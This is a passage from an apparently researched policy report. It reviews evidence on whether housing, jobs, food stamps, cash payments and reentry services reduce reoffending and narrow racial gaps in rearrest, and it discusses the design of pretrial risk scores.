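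Larger programmes for people leaving prison have also included help with housing, with disappointing results. Two federal initiatives, begun in 2003 and 2008, paid states and cities to help with housing, jobs and treatment. Martin and Garcia report in *Reentry Research at NIJ* that neither reduced returns to prison, although the earlier one reduced rearrests. Doleac, who is more critical of such programmes, cites two large evaluations of federally funded services in which the people who got help reoffended more than those who did not. These programmes offered many services at once and none guaranteed a home, so they are a weak test of housing itself, but they do show that help with housing does not automatically lower reoffending.

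Martin and Garcia also warn that studies without a lottery tend to overstate the effects of criminal justice programmes. This applies to the Katrina results and, to a lesser degree, to Chicago's. Doleac concluded in 2018 that there was very little evidence on housing, and that is still true for people leaving prison, even after the Maryland pilot. Denver's trial has improved the evidence, but only for homeless people with many arrests.

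### How much of the racial gap could this close?

Even if housing greatly reduced reoffending among homeless people, it would do little to narrow the gap in rearrest rates between two populations if few people in either are homeless. Suppose that 8% of a county's Black defendants and 4% of its White defendants are homeless, and that housing would lower each one's chance of a new arrest from 90% to 70%. Housing all of them would lower the Black rearrest rate by 1.6 points and the White rate by 0.8, so the gap would shrink by 0.8 points. By comparison, Broward County's gap in the low band was 6.5 points at its widest.

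Less severe housing trouble, such as eviction or moving between relatives, is much more common and could account for more of the gap. The evidence on it is also the weakest. Results from Chicago suggest that preventing an eviction can reduce violence among single people, but the effect on the chance of any arrest is too uncertain to use in a calculation like this one.

### Who can get housing help

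A criminal record can keep someone from getting a home. Federal law permanently bars two groups from public housing and rent vouchers: people subject to lifetime sex offender registration, and people convicted of making methamphetamine in federally assisted housing. A household evicted from such housing over drugs generally has to wait three years before it can be readmitted. Local housing authorities must refuse current users of illegal drugs. They may also refuse applicants over recent drug crimes, violence or other offences that threaten neighbours, so the rules for most people with a record differ from city to city.

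The federal definition of homelessness is another barrier. The director of a reentry programme told Mohammad and colleagues that people coming out of prison do not meet it, which is largely true on the day of release. The definition covers people leaving an institution only if they stayed 90 days or less and were homeless beforehand. Someone who has served two years would normally have to lose a place to stay, or be about to lose one, before qualifying for most federal help with homelessness.

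Federal support for programmes like Denver's has also become less certain. Denver paid for the apartments partly with federal vouchers and did not require tenants to be sober or in treatment. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*, which told federal agencies to end support for Housing First as far as the law allows and to favour places that enforce bans on camping. The Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier, in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson*, that such bans do not violate the constitutional prohibition on cruel and unusual punishment. In November 2025 the housing department announced that no more than 30% of its main homelessness grants could go to permanent housing, and states and cities sued. Grant conditions can change each round, so a city that wanted to copy Denver would have to check the current notice.

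## Does work reduce reoffending?

People who find work after prison have fewer new arrests than people who don't, but most programmes that offer jobs to people leaving prison have done little to reduce arrests. A New York trial of temporary jobs is the best-known exception. Studies covering millions of releases suggest that higher pay and better jobs also slightly reduce returns to prison. Very little of this research compares Black and White people, so it is hard to tell whether work would narrow the racial gap.

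### Why people with jobs might do better anyway

The Vera Institute of Justice says in a fact sheet on California that people who get jobs after jail or prison are far less likely to go back, and that about 87% of participants in a Los Angeles job programme were not arrested within a year. The programme's effect is hard to judge without the arrest rate for similar people who did not take part.

Suppose 1,000 people leave prison and 500 of them have resolved to stay out of trouble. Of these, 60% find a job and 30% are arrested again, whether they work or not. Of the other 500, 20% find a job and 60% are arrested again, also whether they work or not. The 400 people with jobs then have a rearrest rate of 37.5%, compared with 50% for the 600 without. The rates differ only because the people who had resolved to stay out of trouble were more likely to find work, so giving all 1,000 people a job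 would not prevent any arrests.

People who are determined to stay out of trouble may also be more likely to find work. This selection effect is hard to correct for because official files don't record a person's resolve. Arrests can also cause unemployment, since people lose jobs when they go to jail. *Post-prison Employment Quality and Future Criminal Justice Contact* (Labriola 2020) describes another possibility, that parole officers treat any job as a good sign and overlook violations such as occasional drug use. Working parolees would then return to prison less often even if they behaved just like parolees without jobs.

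Work could also have a real effect. Pay reduces the need to steal, and a job fills the day and introduces people to colleagues who stay out of trouble. But Doleac points out that people could spend the extra money on drugs or alcohol, which could lead to more crime. Assigning jobs by lottery can show which effects dominate.

### Temporary jobs in New York

The Center for Employment Opportunities (CEO) gives people on parole in New York City short-term paid work. *More Than a Job* (Redcross, Millenky and colleagues, 2012) followed 977 parolees who entered a lottery in 2004 and 2005. The 568 winners took a five-day class and could then join a crew of about six people that worked at public agencies seven hours a day, four days a week, for daily pay. On the remaining weekday they met staff who helped them look for a permanent job. The other 409 got a shorter class and a room with computers and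 fax machines for job hunting.

About 71% of the winners worked on a crew for at least a day, and they stayed nine weeks on average. After the first year, only about 30% of each group had a job in any quarter, so the programme didn't lead to lasting work for most people. It did reduce some kinds of reoffending, especially among people who joined within three months of leaving prison.

| Within three years | All, CEO | All, comparison | Recently released, CEO | Recently released, comparison |
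|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 48% | 53% | 49% | 59% |
| New conviction | 43% | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| Any time in jail or prison | 58% | 65% | 60% | 71% |

For the whole sample, the difference in arrests could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The evidence for a difference in time in jail or prison is stronger (p = 0.03). Among recently released people, the fall in convictions is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

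It is less certain that the programme works better for people recently released from prison. It lowered arrests by 10 percentage points among them and by 3.5 points among everyone else, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Redcross and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two groups only for misdemeanour convictions and some measures of time in jail. Doleac's review reports that CEO cut misdemeanour convictions by 31%, which matches the figure for recently released people. The cut in the whole sample was 14%.

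The benefit came in the first year, when 35% of the recently released winners had an arrest, a conviction or a spell in custody, compared with 47% of the comparison group. After that, people in the two groups had their first arrest, conviction or spell in custody at similar rates. The programme seems to have helped by getting some people through the months when they were most likely to reoffend. It returned between $1.26 and $3.85 for every dollar spent.

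### Why other programmes did worse

Four programmes in the Midwest offered similar temporary jobs, also by lottery. Their participants were much more likely than the comparison group to be working, but Redcross et al. (2010) found that about a third of each group was arrested again within a year. Arrests did not fall even in the months when the employment gap was largest. This is strong evidence against the idea that any kind of job is enough to reduce reoffending.

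The Midwestern programmes did not use work crews. Redcross and colleagues suggest that CEO's crew supervisors acted as mentors, and CEO participants were more likely than the comparison group to say they felt connected to staff. If mentoring explains the difference in results, the benefit came partly from the supervisors and not from employment alone. The trial cannot separate the two effects because everyone who joined a crew got both a job and a supervisor.

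Later trials also had modest results. According to Doleac, a Milwaukee programme that combined temporary jobs with other services reduced the share of people rearrested within a year from 73% to 65%, but did not reduce returns to prison. The U.S. Department of Labor (2018) tested improved versions of the model and found that 64% of participants worked in the final year of the study, compared with 60% of the comparison group. Participants also earned about $700 more. The three programmes for people leaving prison reduced imprisonment among participants at higher risk of reoffending, but had no significant effect on a broad measure of recidivism.

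Programs that help people find a job but don't guarantee one have done no better. In a large federal trial, according to an opinion article in The Daily Signal, 42.0% of participants and 43.2% of the comparison group were arrested within two years.

Several of these trials found larger effects in some group of participants, but the groups differ from trial to trial. CEO reduced new convictions by 12.8 points among people with four or more earlier convictions and had no significant effect on people with fewer. In a Manhattan Institute study of 219 people, extra job services had no effect overall but helped people with nonviolent records, especially those with the fewest earlier charges. Researchers who test many subgroups will find some differences by chance, so neither result is a safe basis for using risk scores to decide who gets a job.

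### Does work help older people more?

The best-known subgroup result, on age, comes from the National Supported Work programme, which in the 1970s offered jobs by lottery to people who had trouble finding work, including people with criminal records. The sociologist Christopher Uggen reanalysed the data in 2000. According to CrimeSolutions, participants over 26 were less likely to report crimes and arrests than a comparison group of the same age, while younger participants did no better than theirs. Uggen took this to mean that a job can be a turning point for people old enough to want to work.

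*Revisiting the relationship between age, employment, and recidivism* (Nguyen, Thomas and Tostlebe, 2023) closely reproduced this result, but the difference between age groups appeared only at the three-year follow-up, and small flaws in the data could have produced it. The difference did not appear in three other programmes, including CEO. Age may still matter, but the evidence does not justify denying jobs to people in their early twenties, who have the highest rates of rearrest.

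### Higher wages and better jobs

*Local Labor Markets and Criminal Recidivism* (Yang 2016) compares people who left prison when the local job market was strong with people who returned to the same county when it was weak, using data on four million people released in 43 states between 2000 and 2013. Prison release dates have little to do with wages, so the two groups should be similar. A 1% rise in the local wages of men without a college education reduced the risk of returning to prison by 0.46%. Real wages typically grow by about 5% in an economic upswing, which would reduce the risk by about 2.3%.

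Wages in construction and manufacturing mattered most, and Yang notes that these industries are relatively willing to hire people with records. Wages in professional services and management made no clear difference. *Good jobs and recidivism* (Schnepel, 2018) found a similar pattern among 1.7 million people released in California between 1993 and 2008. More openings in construction and manufacturing reduced reoffending, but more openings in lower-paid work did not. Apolitical lists food services and retail among the industries with no detectable effect.

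These studies measure job markets, so they can't show whether the people who stayed out of prison were the ones who got the jobs. A stronger economy may help a parent or partner who then pays the rent. It may also change how much there is to steal or how many police a county can afford, though Yang's results held up after adjusting for spending on police and prisons. Her data also leave out arrests that don't lead to prison.

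Labriola had individual employment records for nearly all the Michigan parolees whom Morenoff and Harding had studied. Manufacturing, transport and warehousing were the best industries by pay, job tenure and union coverage, and temporary staffing agencies were the worst. To reduce selection bias, Labriola compared people whose age, schooling and criminal record made them equally likely to get a good job but who ended up in different kinds of work. Those who started in the best industries had fewer arrests within two years than those who started at staffing agencies. The results were mixed across a wider range of industries. Low-quality work was no better than no work at preventing a return to prison.

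The method cannot adjust for motivation or other factors missing from the files, so some selection bias may remain. Still, if bad jobs do not help, that would explain why programmes offering low-paid temporary work have had so little effect. Doleac offers two other explanations. People just out of prison may be a bad influence on one another at work, and a strong economy may reduce reoffending mainly through its effect on friends and family. CEO's crews are evidence against the first explanation, because everyone on them was on parole and they still reduced reoffending.

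Raising the minimum wage also reduces reoffending slightly. Agan and Makowsky (2023), in *The Minimum Wage, EITC, and Criminal Recidivism*, found that a $0.50 increase reduces the chance of returning to prison within three years by 2.15%, so a return rate of 35%, for example, would fall to about 34.2%. The reduction was mostly in returns for property and drug crimes, which suggests that higher income is the reason. If so, giving people cash without a job might reduce reoffending as much.

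### The latest federal evaluation

Between 2017 and 2019 the US Labor Department gave almost $250 million to 116 organisations that help people with criminal records find work. *Summary of Findings from the Reentry Project Grants Evaluation* (Shiferaw, Geckeler and colleagues) compared 1,198 participants with 16,032 people who had used ordinary job centres. The participants were 5.1 percentage points more likely to have a new conviction within two and a half years. They were also less likely to have a job at the end of that period, and earned $693 less over two quarters.

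The programmes probably did not cause most of this difference. They recruited people with serious records, whereas job centres serve anyone, and the researchers had no data on past sentences or time in prison. When they compared only people with felony charges, the difference in new convictions was small and not statistically significant. CLEAR (2026), the Labor Department's clearinghouse for research on employment programmes, rated the causal evidence low because the two groups may have differed from the start.

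The evaluation provides even less evidence about the effect of having a job, because only 2.3% of the wider group of participants got on-the-job training and only 1.3% got a registered apprenticeship. Most of the others got advice, case management or classes, often during the pandemic.

### Race and a record in the hiring queue

People leaving prison do not have equal access to jobs. The sociologists Bruce Western and Catherine Sirois followed people released in the Boston area for a year and found that Black and Hispanic people earned less than White people, even after accounting for schooling, health and criminal history. White people found good jobs through friends and relatives more often than Black and Hispanic people did.

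Employers also discriminate. For a study published in 2003, Devah Pager sent matched young men, some of them claiming a criminal record, to apply in person for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. Employers called back 34% of White applicants without a record and 17% of those with one, compared with 14% and 5% of Black applicants. White applicants with a record did slightly better than Black applicants without one. *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (2026), a law review article, cites Pager's argument that Black people are "doubly disadvantaged" because they are more likely to go to prison and are hurt more by it when they apply for work. The article also estimates that about 80 million American adults, nearly one in three, have some kind of criminal record.

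Hjalmarsson, Lindquist and colleagues (2025), in *Job Sorting and the Labor Market Effects of a Criminal Record*, found that a record pushes people towards firms that are more willing to hire them and reduces their earnings at every type of firm. *Understanding Criminal Record Penalties in the Labor Market* (2025) attributes most of the earnings gap to differences that follow workers from firm to firm, so getting people into better-paying firms would close only a small part of it. Employers can become more willing to hire people with records, though. When a small firm in Hjalmarsson and colleagues' data took on a manager who had more experience of people with records, it hired more of them, with no detectable loss of productivity.

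### Hiding the record

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on the application form, but employers can still check later. HR Dive, a trade publication, counts at least 27 states with such laws, and the Harvard Kennedy School counts 36.

The laws can backfire if employers who can't ask about a record guess from an applicant's race whether they have one. Doleac describes an experiment by Agan and Starr, who sent thousands of fictitious applications to employers in New York City and New Jersey before and after the laws took effect. Before, employers called back Black and White applicants at nearly the same rate. Afterwards, they called back Black applicants significantly less often. The new rate for Black applicants was between the old rates for those with and without records, so Black applicants without records got fewer callbacks than before. White applicants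 were called back slightly more often than White applicants without records had been before.

Doleac's study with Hansen measured employment rather than callbacks, and found that ban-the-box laws reduced it by 5% among young Black men with little education. Studies that followed people with records found no gain in employment in Seattle and a loss in Massachusetts. But HR Dive reports a University of Chicago study in which the laws had little effect on less-educated men. CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* describes research by Craigie, who found that the laws helped people with records get government jobs and saw no sign of racial stereotyping. Public employers may follow the rules more closely than private ones, and Craigie accepts that the evidence on private employers is mixed.

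Clearing criminal records goes further than hiding them until an interview. According to Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety*, 13 states and the District of Columbia have passed laws since 2018 that make records easier to seal. But *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* finds that removing an existing record does not improve employment or earnings on average. Gig work on online platforms is the exception, because these platforms often check workers' records but not their past jobs. For other jobs, removal may come too late, since people who spent years shut out of good jobs still have a thin work history.

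The same problem could arise with hiring software. The Vera Institute of Justice's *AI Hiring Tools Could Lock Out People with Conviction Histories* warns that automated screening could exclude people before anyone reads their applications. A program that ranks applicants by recent experience could do this without any information about convictions, because a prison sentence leaves a gap of several years in a person's work history. Sealing the record or legally limiting the questions on application forms would not remove that gap.

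Certificates of rehabilitation give employers more information about applicants with criminal records instead of hiding the records. In an Ohio experiment that Doleac describes, fictitious applicants with a year-old felony conviction and a court-issued certificate got as many callbacks as applicants with no record. The certificate may reassure employers about the applicant, or it may protect them from lawsuits if the person they hire causes harm. Whether certificates reduce reoffending is unknown.

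### Would more work narrow the racial gap?

Yang's study is the best evidence that work might reduce reoffending. A 1% rise in wages reduced the risk of returning to prison by 0.54% for Black people and 0.36% for White people, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04). But the effect on the racial gap in returns to prison is small. If 30% of Black people and 25% of White people would otherwise return, a 5% rise in wages for everyone would reduce those shares to about 29.3% and 24.6%, shrinking the gap from 5 points to about 4.7.

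A programme can also narrow the gap in percentage points while reducing rearrest by the same proportion among Black and White people. If work reduced rearrest by a tenth in both groups, Broward County's corrected base rates would fall from 43% to 38.7% for Black defendants and from 30% to 27% for White defendants. The gap would narrow from 13 points to 11.7, but Black defendants would still be rearrested 1.43 times as often as White defendants.

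None of the job trials described here shows whether Black participants gained more than White ones. Most people in the New York trial were Black or Hispanic, which makes comparison with White participants difficult. The federal grants evaluation broke down its results by race. Black participants had more new convictions than the Black comparison group, while White participants did not differ significantly from the White comparison group. The poor matching could explain this result too.

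If a job programme cut rearrest from about 50% by 10 percentage points among Black participants and by 5 points among White participants, a trial would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. This assumes participants are split equally by race and between the programme and the comparison group. A trial of that size would have nearly thirteen times as many people as took part in New York.

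## Do food aid, cash and support services reduce reoffending?

Food aid and cash probably reduce reoffending a little, mainly by reducing crimes that bring in money. The evidence on support services is less certain. Two of the American studies below, one on cash and one on a reentry service, compare results by race. Both report larger benefits for Black participants, but neither comparison is reliable enough to show that such help would narrow the racial gap in rearrest.

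### Going without food on probation

Food insecurity means that a person can't count on getting enough decent food, usually for lack of money. The US Department of Agriculture measures it with ten questions about experiences such as skipping meals and going hungry. Three or more "yes" answers count as food insecurity, and six or more count as very low food security.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Food acquisition methods and correlates of food insecurity in adults on probation*, surveyed 304 people at a Rhode Island probation office. About 70% were food insecure and 48% had very low food security, compared with 12.8% and 6.1% of the state's population. The survey covered only the previous 30 days and the state figures a whole year, so the comparison probably understates the gap. But the participants were volunteers who received a $25 gift card, which may have attracted people who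 were short of money. Rates may be higher still just after prison. Dong, Must and colleagues (2018), in *Competing priorities that rival health in adults on probation in Rhode Island*, cite a pilot study in which 91% of recently released prisoners were food insecure and 37% had gone a whole day without eating because they had no money.

In the Rhode Island survey, 73% of people were already getting food stamps, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). One man interviewed at the same office said he had to stretch his food through the last two weeks of each month.

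Risk tools rarely ask about food. Getting food aid could raise someone's risk score on the LSI-R, depending on how staff interpret its question about social assistance.

No published study appears to have tested whether food insecurity explains part of the racial gap in risk scores. To explain a gap among people already on probation, it would have to be more common in one group or do that group more harm. In the Rhode Island survey, 67% of Black and 66% of White participants were food insecure, but only 45 participants were Black, so the true rates could differ substantially. Nationally, *Food Insecurity Among Older Adults with a History of Incarceration* (Sneed and Jordan, 2022) found that a history of incarceration was associated with 78% higher odds of food insecurity among older Black adults and 127% higher odds among older White adults. Food insecurity could still contribute to the gap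 if Black families experience it more often before any member has a criminal record.

Testing this will become harder. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the Trump administration announced in autumn 2025 that it would stop publishing food insecurity data.

### The lifetime ban on food stamps

In 1996 Congress permanently barred people convicted of drug felonies from food stamps and cash welfare, but let states soften or drop the ban. The law took a regular income away from only some people leaving prison, so researchers could compare them with the others.

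Florida applied the lifetime ban on food stamps only to drug traffickers who committed their offence on or after 23 August 1996. Those who offended earlier could still get food stamps after prison. *Snapping Back* (Tuttle, 2018) compared about 1,000 people whose offences fell within 240 days of that date. It used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend line to the outcomes of people who offended before the date and another to those who offended after it. The jump between the two lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect of the ban.

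This works only if nothing else changed at the cutoff. Tuttle found no jump in the number of trafficking offences, or in the offenders' risk of returning to prison, as predicted from their age, record and sentence. News archives from the time contain almost nothing about the ban, so not many people could have changed their behaviour to avoid it.

The food stamp ban raised the chance of ever returning to a Florida prison by 9.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 16.4% among people who had offended shortly before the cutoff. Most of the increase was in crimes that bring in money, such as theft and drug dealing, which is consistent with people replacing lost income. Food stamps made up about 20% of the gross income that male recipients in Florida reported. But the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 17.2 points, so the ban may have increased returns to prison by anywhere from about 10%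 to about 100%.

Yang (2017), in *Does Public Assistance Reduce Recidivism?*, found that eligibility for food stamps and welfare reduced one-year recidivism by 10%. Yang used prison records on five million people and differences in when states lifted the ban on these benefits for drug offenders. Suppose that after a state lifts the ban, the share who return to prison within a year falls from 20% to 17% among drug offenders and from 22% to 21% among other released prisoners. The drop is 2 points larger for drug offenders. If it is also half a point larger for them in states that kept the ban, the estimated effect of lifting it is 1.5 points. Tuttle points out that if a state changes other policies on drug offenders in the year it lifts the ban, the estimate would include the effects of those changes.

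*A Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Public Assistance on Prisoner Recidivism* (Luallen, Edgerton and Rabideau, 2018) found that the ban on public assistance had no measurable effect on recidivism among drug offenders overall, whether men or women.

### Why the results differ

Tuttle attributes much of the difference to the dates used. The date of the offence decided who was subject to the ban, but Luallen and colleagues' data did not include it, so they used the date of admission to prison, which can be months or years later. If only one in five people who entered prison soon after the cutoff had also committed their offence after it, a true effect of 9.5 points would look like an effect of 1.9 points, which is easy to miss. When Tuttle repeated the Florida analysis with conviction dates, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

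The length of follow-up also differs. Luallen and colleagues looked at the first three years after release, and the effect in Florida within three years was also small and not significant. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yang found an effect within one year. But Yang's sample was large enough to detect a change of one or two points, which a study of 1,000 people would miss.

All three studies are compatible with an increase of about a tenth in returns to prison. That increase falls just inside Tuttle's confidence interval, and Luallen and colleagues could have missed it. Tuttle's estimate of 9.5 points is probably too high, because in a small study an estimated effect usually has to be large to reach statistical significance.

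Evidence from California also suggests a small effect. Naomi Sugie and Carol Newark compared people convicted of drug felonies in the three months before the ban with people convicted in the three months after it. Their summary of the study, Scholars Strategy Network's *Repealing the Food Stamps Ban Can Reduce Recidivism*, reports that the ban raised the risk of arrest at any given time by 4%. The increase was 9% in counties where food stamps were easy to get, with no notable difference where they were hard to get. That pattern is a good sign that losing food stamps caused the increase, since a ban can do little harm where few people could have claimed them anyway. However, Sugie and Newark sorted people by conviction date, so if Tuttle is right about the rule, some of their "banned" group were eligible and the true effect is larger.

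The ban may also have done lasting harm to families. Mueller-Smith, Reeves and colleagues (2023) linked criminal records to federal data and found that people subject to the ban were still less likely to get food stamps long after states had revoked it. The adults' other outcomes changed little, but their children did worse in both the short and long run. Repealing a ban may not be enough if people don't know or don't believe that they can apply again.

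### Who can get food stamps now

Every state except South Carolina has dropped or modified the drug ban, according to Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Accessing SNAP and TANF Benefits after a Drug Conviction*. In South Carolina, a single drug felony still means a lifetime ban. A bill to opt the state out went to a House committee in January 2026, according to LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4801* (2026). Scholars Strategy Network counts 21 states with modified bans. Missouri, for example, requires applicants to take drug tests at their own expense, and Kansas bars people for life after a second drug felony.

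Prison Policy Initiative's *Hunger as punishment* (2026) describes a patchwork of state laws and administrative choices that further limit access to food aid for people on probation. In testimony on a Connecticut proposal, Prison Policy Initiative counted 39 states with some kind of disqualification related to probation violations. That count includes states that only put discouraging questions on the application form.

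The work requirement probably affects more people leaving prison than the drug ban does. Under a 2025 federal law, adults aged 18 to 64 who don't qualify for an exception must work or train for 80 hours a month, or lose food stamps after three months in any 36 (Benefit Bull, *SNAP Work Requirements in 2026*, 2026). The upper age limit used to be 54. The law also ended the exemptions for veterans, homeless people and young adults who had recently left foster care (South Carolina Department of Social Services, *New federal SNAP work requirements take effect in South Carolina*). States can now waive the rule only in areas where unemployment is above 10%. In November 2026 the Department of Agriculture proposed regulations to match the law, with comments due by 10 December, but the law already applies.

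The requirement of eighty hours a month is hard to meet just after prison, when most of the Michigan parolees had no reported job. People can meet it through training instead, but Drug Policy Alliance (2025), which campaigns for repeal of the drug ban, notes that the ban also bars people from SNAP's job training.

The food stamp work requirement may raise reoffending slightly. Sungjin Lee matched prison records from 37 states between 2000 and 2019 to the rules in force in each county. ICPSR's *National Corrections Reporting Program data help show impact of SNAP work requirements* (2026), a post from a social science data archive, reports that people without drug convictions were 2.27% more likely to return to prison within three years if they were subject to the requirement. The effect was strongest among young men. If 35% would otherwise return, the requirement would raise that to about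 35.8%. Lee studied an earlier version of the rule, and the current one covers more people and allows fewer exemptions. More than 5 million people have lost food stamps since 2025, according to CBS News' *Millions of Americans are losing SNAP benefits*, though not all of them because of the work requirement.

### Losing disability benefits at 18

The 1996 welfare law also introduced a review at 18, under the stricter adult standard, for children receiving Supplemental Security Income, a monthly payment for poor people with disabilities. Young people who turned 18 just after the law took effect were much more likely to lose the payment than those who had turned 18 just before.

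Manasi Deshpande and Michael Mueller-Smith compared these two groups in a 2022 study. Losing the benefit increased criminal charges by 20% over the next two decades, and charges for crimes that bring in money, such as theft and fraud, rose by 60%. Earlier work by Deshpande, which Tuttle cites, found that young people who lost the benefit worked more, but not enough to replace the lost income.

This is stronger evidence than any of the food stamp studies that income affects crime, because the payment is much larger and the follow-up much longer. It is less informative about reentry, since these were teenagers with disabilities and not people coming out of prison. But if someone with a disability and a low risk score loses a monthly income, a list of past convictions can't reflect that loss.

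### Cash after prison

Most American states give people a small sum when they leave prison, usually $10 to $50. In the 1970s, researchers randomly chose some people leaving prison to receive larger payments, first in Baltimore and then in Texas and Georgia, where the experiment was called the Transitional Aid Research Project. The payments worked like unemployment benefits and lasted for weeks or months.

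Tuttle's review of these experiments reports that financial aid reduced rearrest for property crime by about 8% to 27%, while its effect on arrests of all kinds was less clear. In their Texas and Georgia experiment, Berk, Lenihan and Rossi found no effect when they compared the groups directly. They found a reduction only with a statistical model that accounted for the effect of the payments on work.

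The proposed explanation is that the payments had two opposing effects. Money reduced the need to steal, but the programmes typically cut the payment by a dollar for every dollar earned. Someone receiving $70 a week who took a job paying $100 would be only $30 better off, so many people stayed out of work, and having no job may have led some of them back to crime. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the lottery result, because it depends on a model that has to account for other differences between people with and without jobs.

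The Returning Citizens Stimulus avoided this problem because it didn't take money back from people who found jobs. The Center for Employment Opportunities, which ran the New York work crews, launched it in 28 cities in April 2020. People who had left prison or jail within the past year and worked 20 hours a week or less could get up to $2,750 in three payments. The first came at enrolment, and the others after 30 and 60 days if the person had met a goal such as writing a CV or attending a job workshop. About 80% got all three. Two months after the first payment, 61% reported spending some of the money on food and 58% on regular costs such as rent and transport.

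*Support for the Journey Home* (Schwartz, 2025), a study by the research organisation MDRC, compared participants who had left California state prisons for Los Angeles or Alameda County in 2020 with a similar number of non-participants, matching the groups on their recorded characteristics.

| Outcome, months after release | Stimulus | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any parole violation, 6 months | 8.4% | 14.4% | below 0.001 |
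| Any parole violation, 12 months | 20.3% | 23.8% | 0.08 |
| Any parole violation, 18 months | 23.5% | 25.3% | 0.37 |
| Return to state prison, 18 months | 3.1% | 5.0% | 0.06 |
| Return to state prison, 30 months | 8.4% | 11.0% | 0.07 |

The difference in parole violations shrank from 6 points to less than 2 within a year, so the cash may have delayed many violations without preventing them.

MDRC warns against relying on the figures for return to prison. Places were not allocated by lottery, and most participants came through reentry organisations and personal contacts, so they may have had more support from the start. MDRC tested whether such a hidden difference could have produced its results. The findings on parole violations held up, but those on return to prison did not.

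Timing could also make the programme look more effective than it was. People had to be out of custody to enrol, and could do so weeks or months after release, but MDRC counted outcomes from the day of release. Someone who went back into custody after three weeks could be in the comparison group but was unlikely to have joined the programme. Unless the matching dealt with this, part of the early difference comes from the enrolment rules rather than the money.

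Black participants had a larger reduction in violent parole violations within 12 months than other participants did. MDRC also found two significant differences between age groups, bringing the total to four. Its main tables contain 20 outcomes, so if it tested each by race and by age, chance alone would produce two to four such differences, depending on the significance threshold.

### Paying people to visit a reentry service

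*Recidivism and Barriers to Reintegration* (Castillo, Linardi and Petrie, 2024), which Han and colleagues cite, reports an experiment on support services conducted with a Pittsburgh non-profit. The non-profit helps people who have been in prison or jail get clothing, food and identity cards and look for housing and jobs. It also offers mentoring and support groups. Most of its clients came only once.

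Because the non-profit would not turn anyone away, the researchers randomly assigned an incentive to return rather than access to the service. Each participant picked a sealed envelope containing a card that promised $50 for three more visits within a year, $50 for five, or nothing. Between October 2018 and March 2020, 531 people joined, and the researchers added the records of 200 other clients to the group without an offer.

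Both offers increased visits. Over the next year, people without an offer made 1.98 visits on average, compared with 2.51 for those with the five-visit offer and 3.07 for those with the three-visit offer. But neither offer had a statistically significant effect on arrests within three years. The estimated effect was a reduction of 5.7 percentage points for the three-visit offer (standard error 4.6) and an increase of 2.9 points for the five-visit offer (standard error 5.9).

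The headline estimate that one extra visit reduced rearrest by 6.2 percentage points comes from the kind of calculation Kirk used for Hurricane Katrina, which assumes that the extra visits caused the whole reduction. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, the three-visit offer produced 1.16 extra visits per person, and dividing its 5.7-point reduction in rearrest by 1.16 gives 4.9 points per visit. The published 6.2 combines both offers and lets their effect on visits differ by race. Its standard error is 3.6, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 13 points to an increase of about 1.

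That figure assumes that the offer affected arrests only through visits and not, for instance, through the $50 itself, which seems reasonable for such a small sum. It also assumes that the offer led no one to make fewer visits, and that a third visit has the same effect as a fifth. The result applies only to people whom $50 could persuade to come back, all of whom had already visited the office at least once.

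Castillo and colleagues conclude that Black participants account for the reduction in arrests. Black and non-Black participants made almost the same number of visits when they received no offer, but Black participants responded much more strongly to the offers.

| Three-visit offer | Everyone | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra visits per person | 1.16 | 1.88 | 0.49 |
| Change in arrests within three years, in points | −5.7 | −9.3 | −0.4 |
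| Change per extra visit, by simple division | −4.9 | −4.9 | −0.8 |
| Change per extra visit, as published | −6.2 | −29.6 | +19.6 |

The published estimates by race are hard to believe. If each visit reduced arrests among Black participants by 29.6 percentage points, 1.88 extra visits would have reduced them by about 56 points, but the offer reduced them by 9.3. Only about 30% of people in the study would have been arrested without extra visits, so a reduction of 56 points is impossible. The 29.6 might be the difference between the two groups' effects, although the paper presents it as the effect for Black participants. In that case, the effect for Black participants would be about 10 points per visit. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that the study was slightly too small to compare arrests by race, because the pandemic ended recruitment early.

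The finding on visits is more solid, and it may help to explain why larger programmes have had disappointing results. Many people in earlier trials of reentry services used only part of what was offered, so those trials may have tested only a small amount of support. Doleac has suggested another reason, that case managers bring extra scrutiny and so uncover more violations. In Pittsburgh, people chose their own services and nobody supervised them. Visits for counselling, mentoring, peer support or help with jobs were associated with the largest reductions in arrests, but the lottery did not assign the type of visit, so people who were already doing better may have chosen these services.

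Even the simpler comparison by race is uncertain. The three-visit offer reduced arrests by 8.9 points more among Black participants than among the others, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The participants were also 43 years old on average and had all been in custody before, so they were quite unlike the low-scoring defendants among whom Han and colleagues found a gap.

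## What can changing the risk score achieve?

Designers can change a risk score by dropping questions, adding information or setting a different cutoff for each group. These changes can narrow the gap in scores between groups and alter which defendants a court labels higher risk, often with little loss of accuracy. They achieve less where the groups actually fail at different rates. Most of the evidence comes from pretrial tools in the United States.

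### Dropping a question in Virginia

The Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) estimates whether a defendant released before trial will fail, for instance by missing court. The original version gave defendants a higher score if they had lived at their address for less than a year. Among White defendants, 17.0% of those who had moved within the year failed, compared with 14.0% of the rest. Among people of colour, the figures were 16.1% and 14.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The question raised the scores of people of colour who had recently moved without good evidence that moving predicted failure for them. The state's 2016 revision dropped the question and kept one about employment.

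As with the Broward risk bands, a result that is significant in one group but not the other does not establish a real difference between the groups. Whether or not they differ, dropping the question lost little predictive information, because even among White defendants who had recently moved, 83% did not fail.

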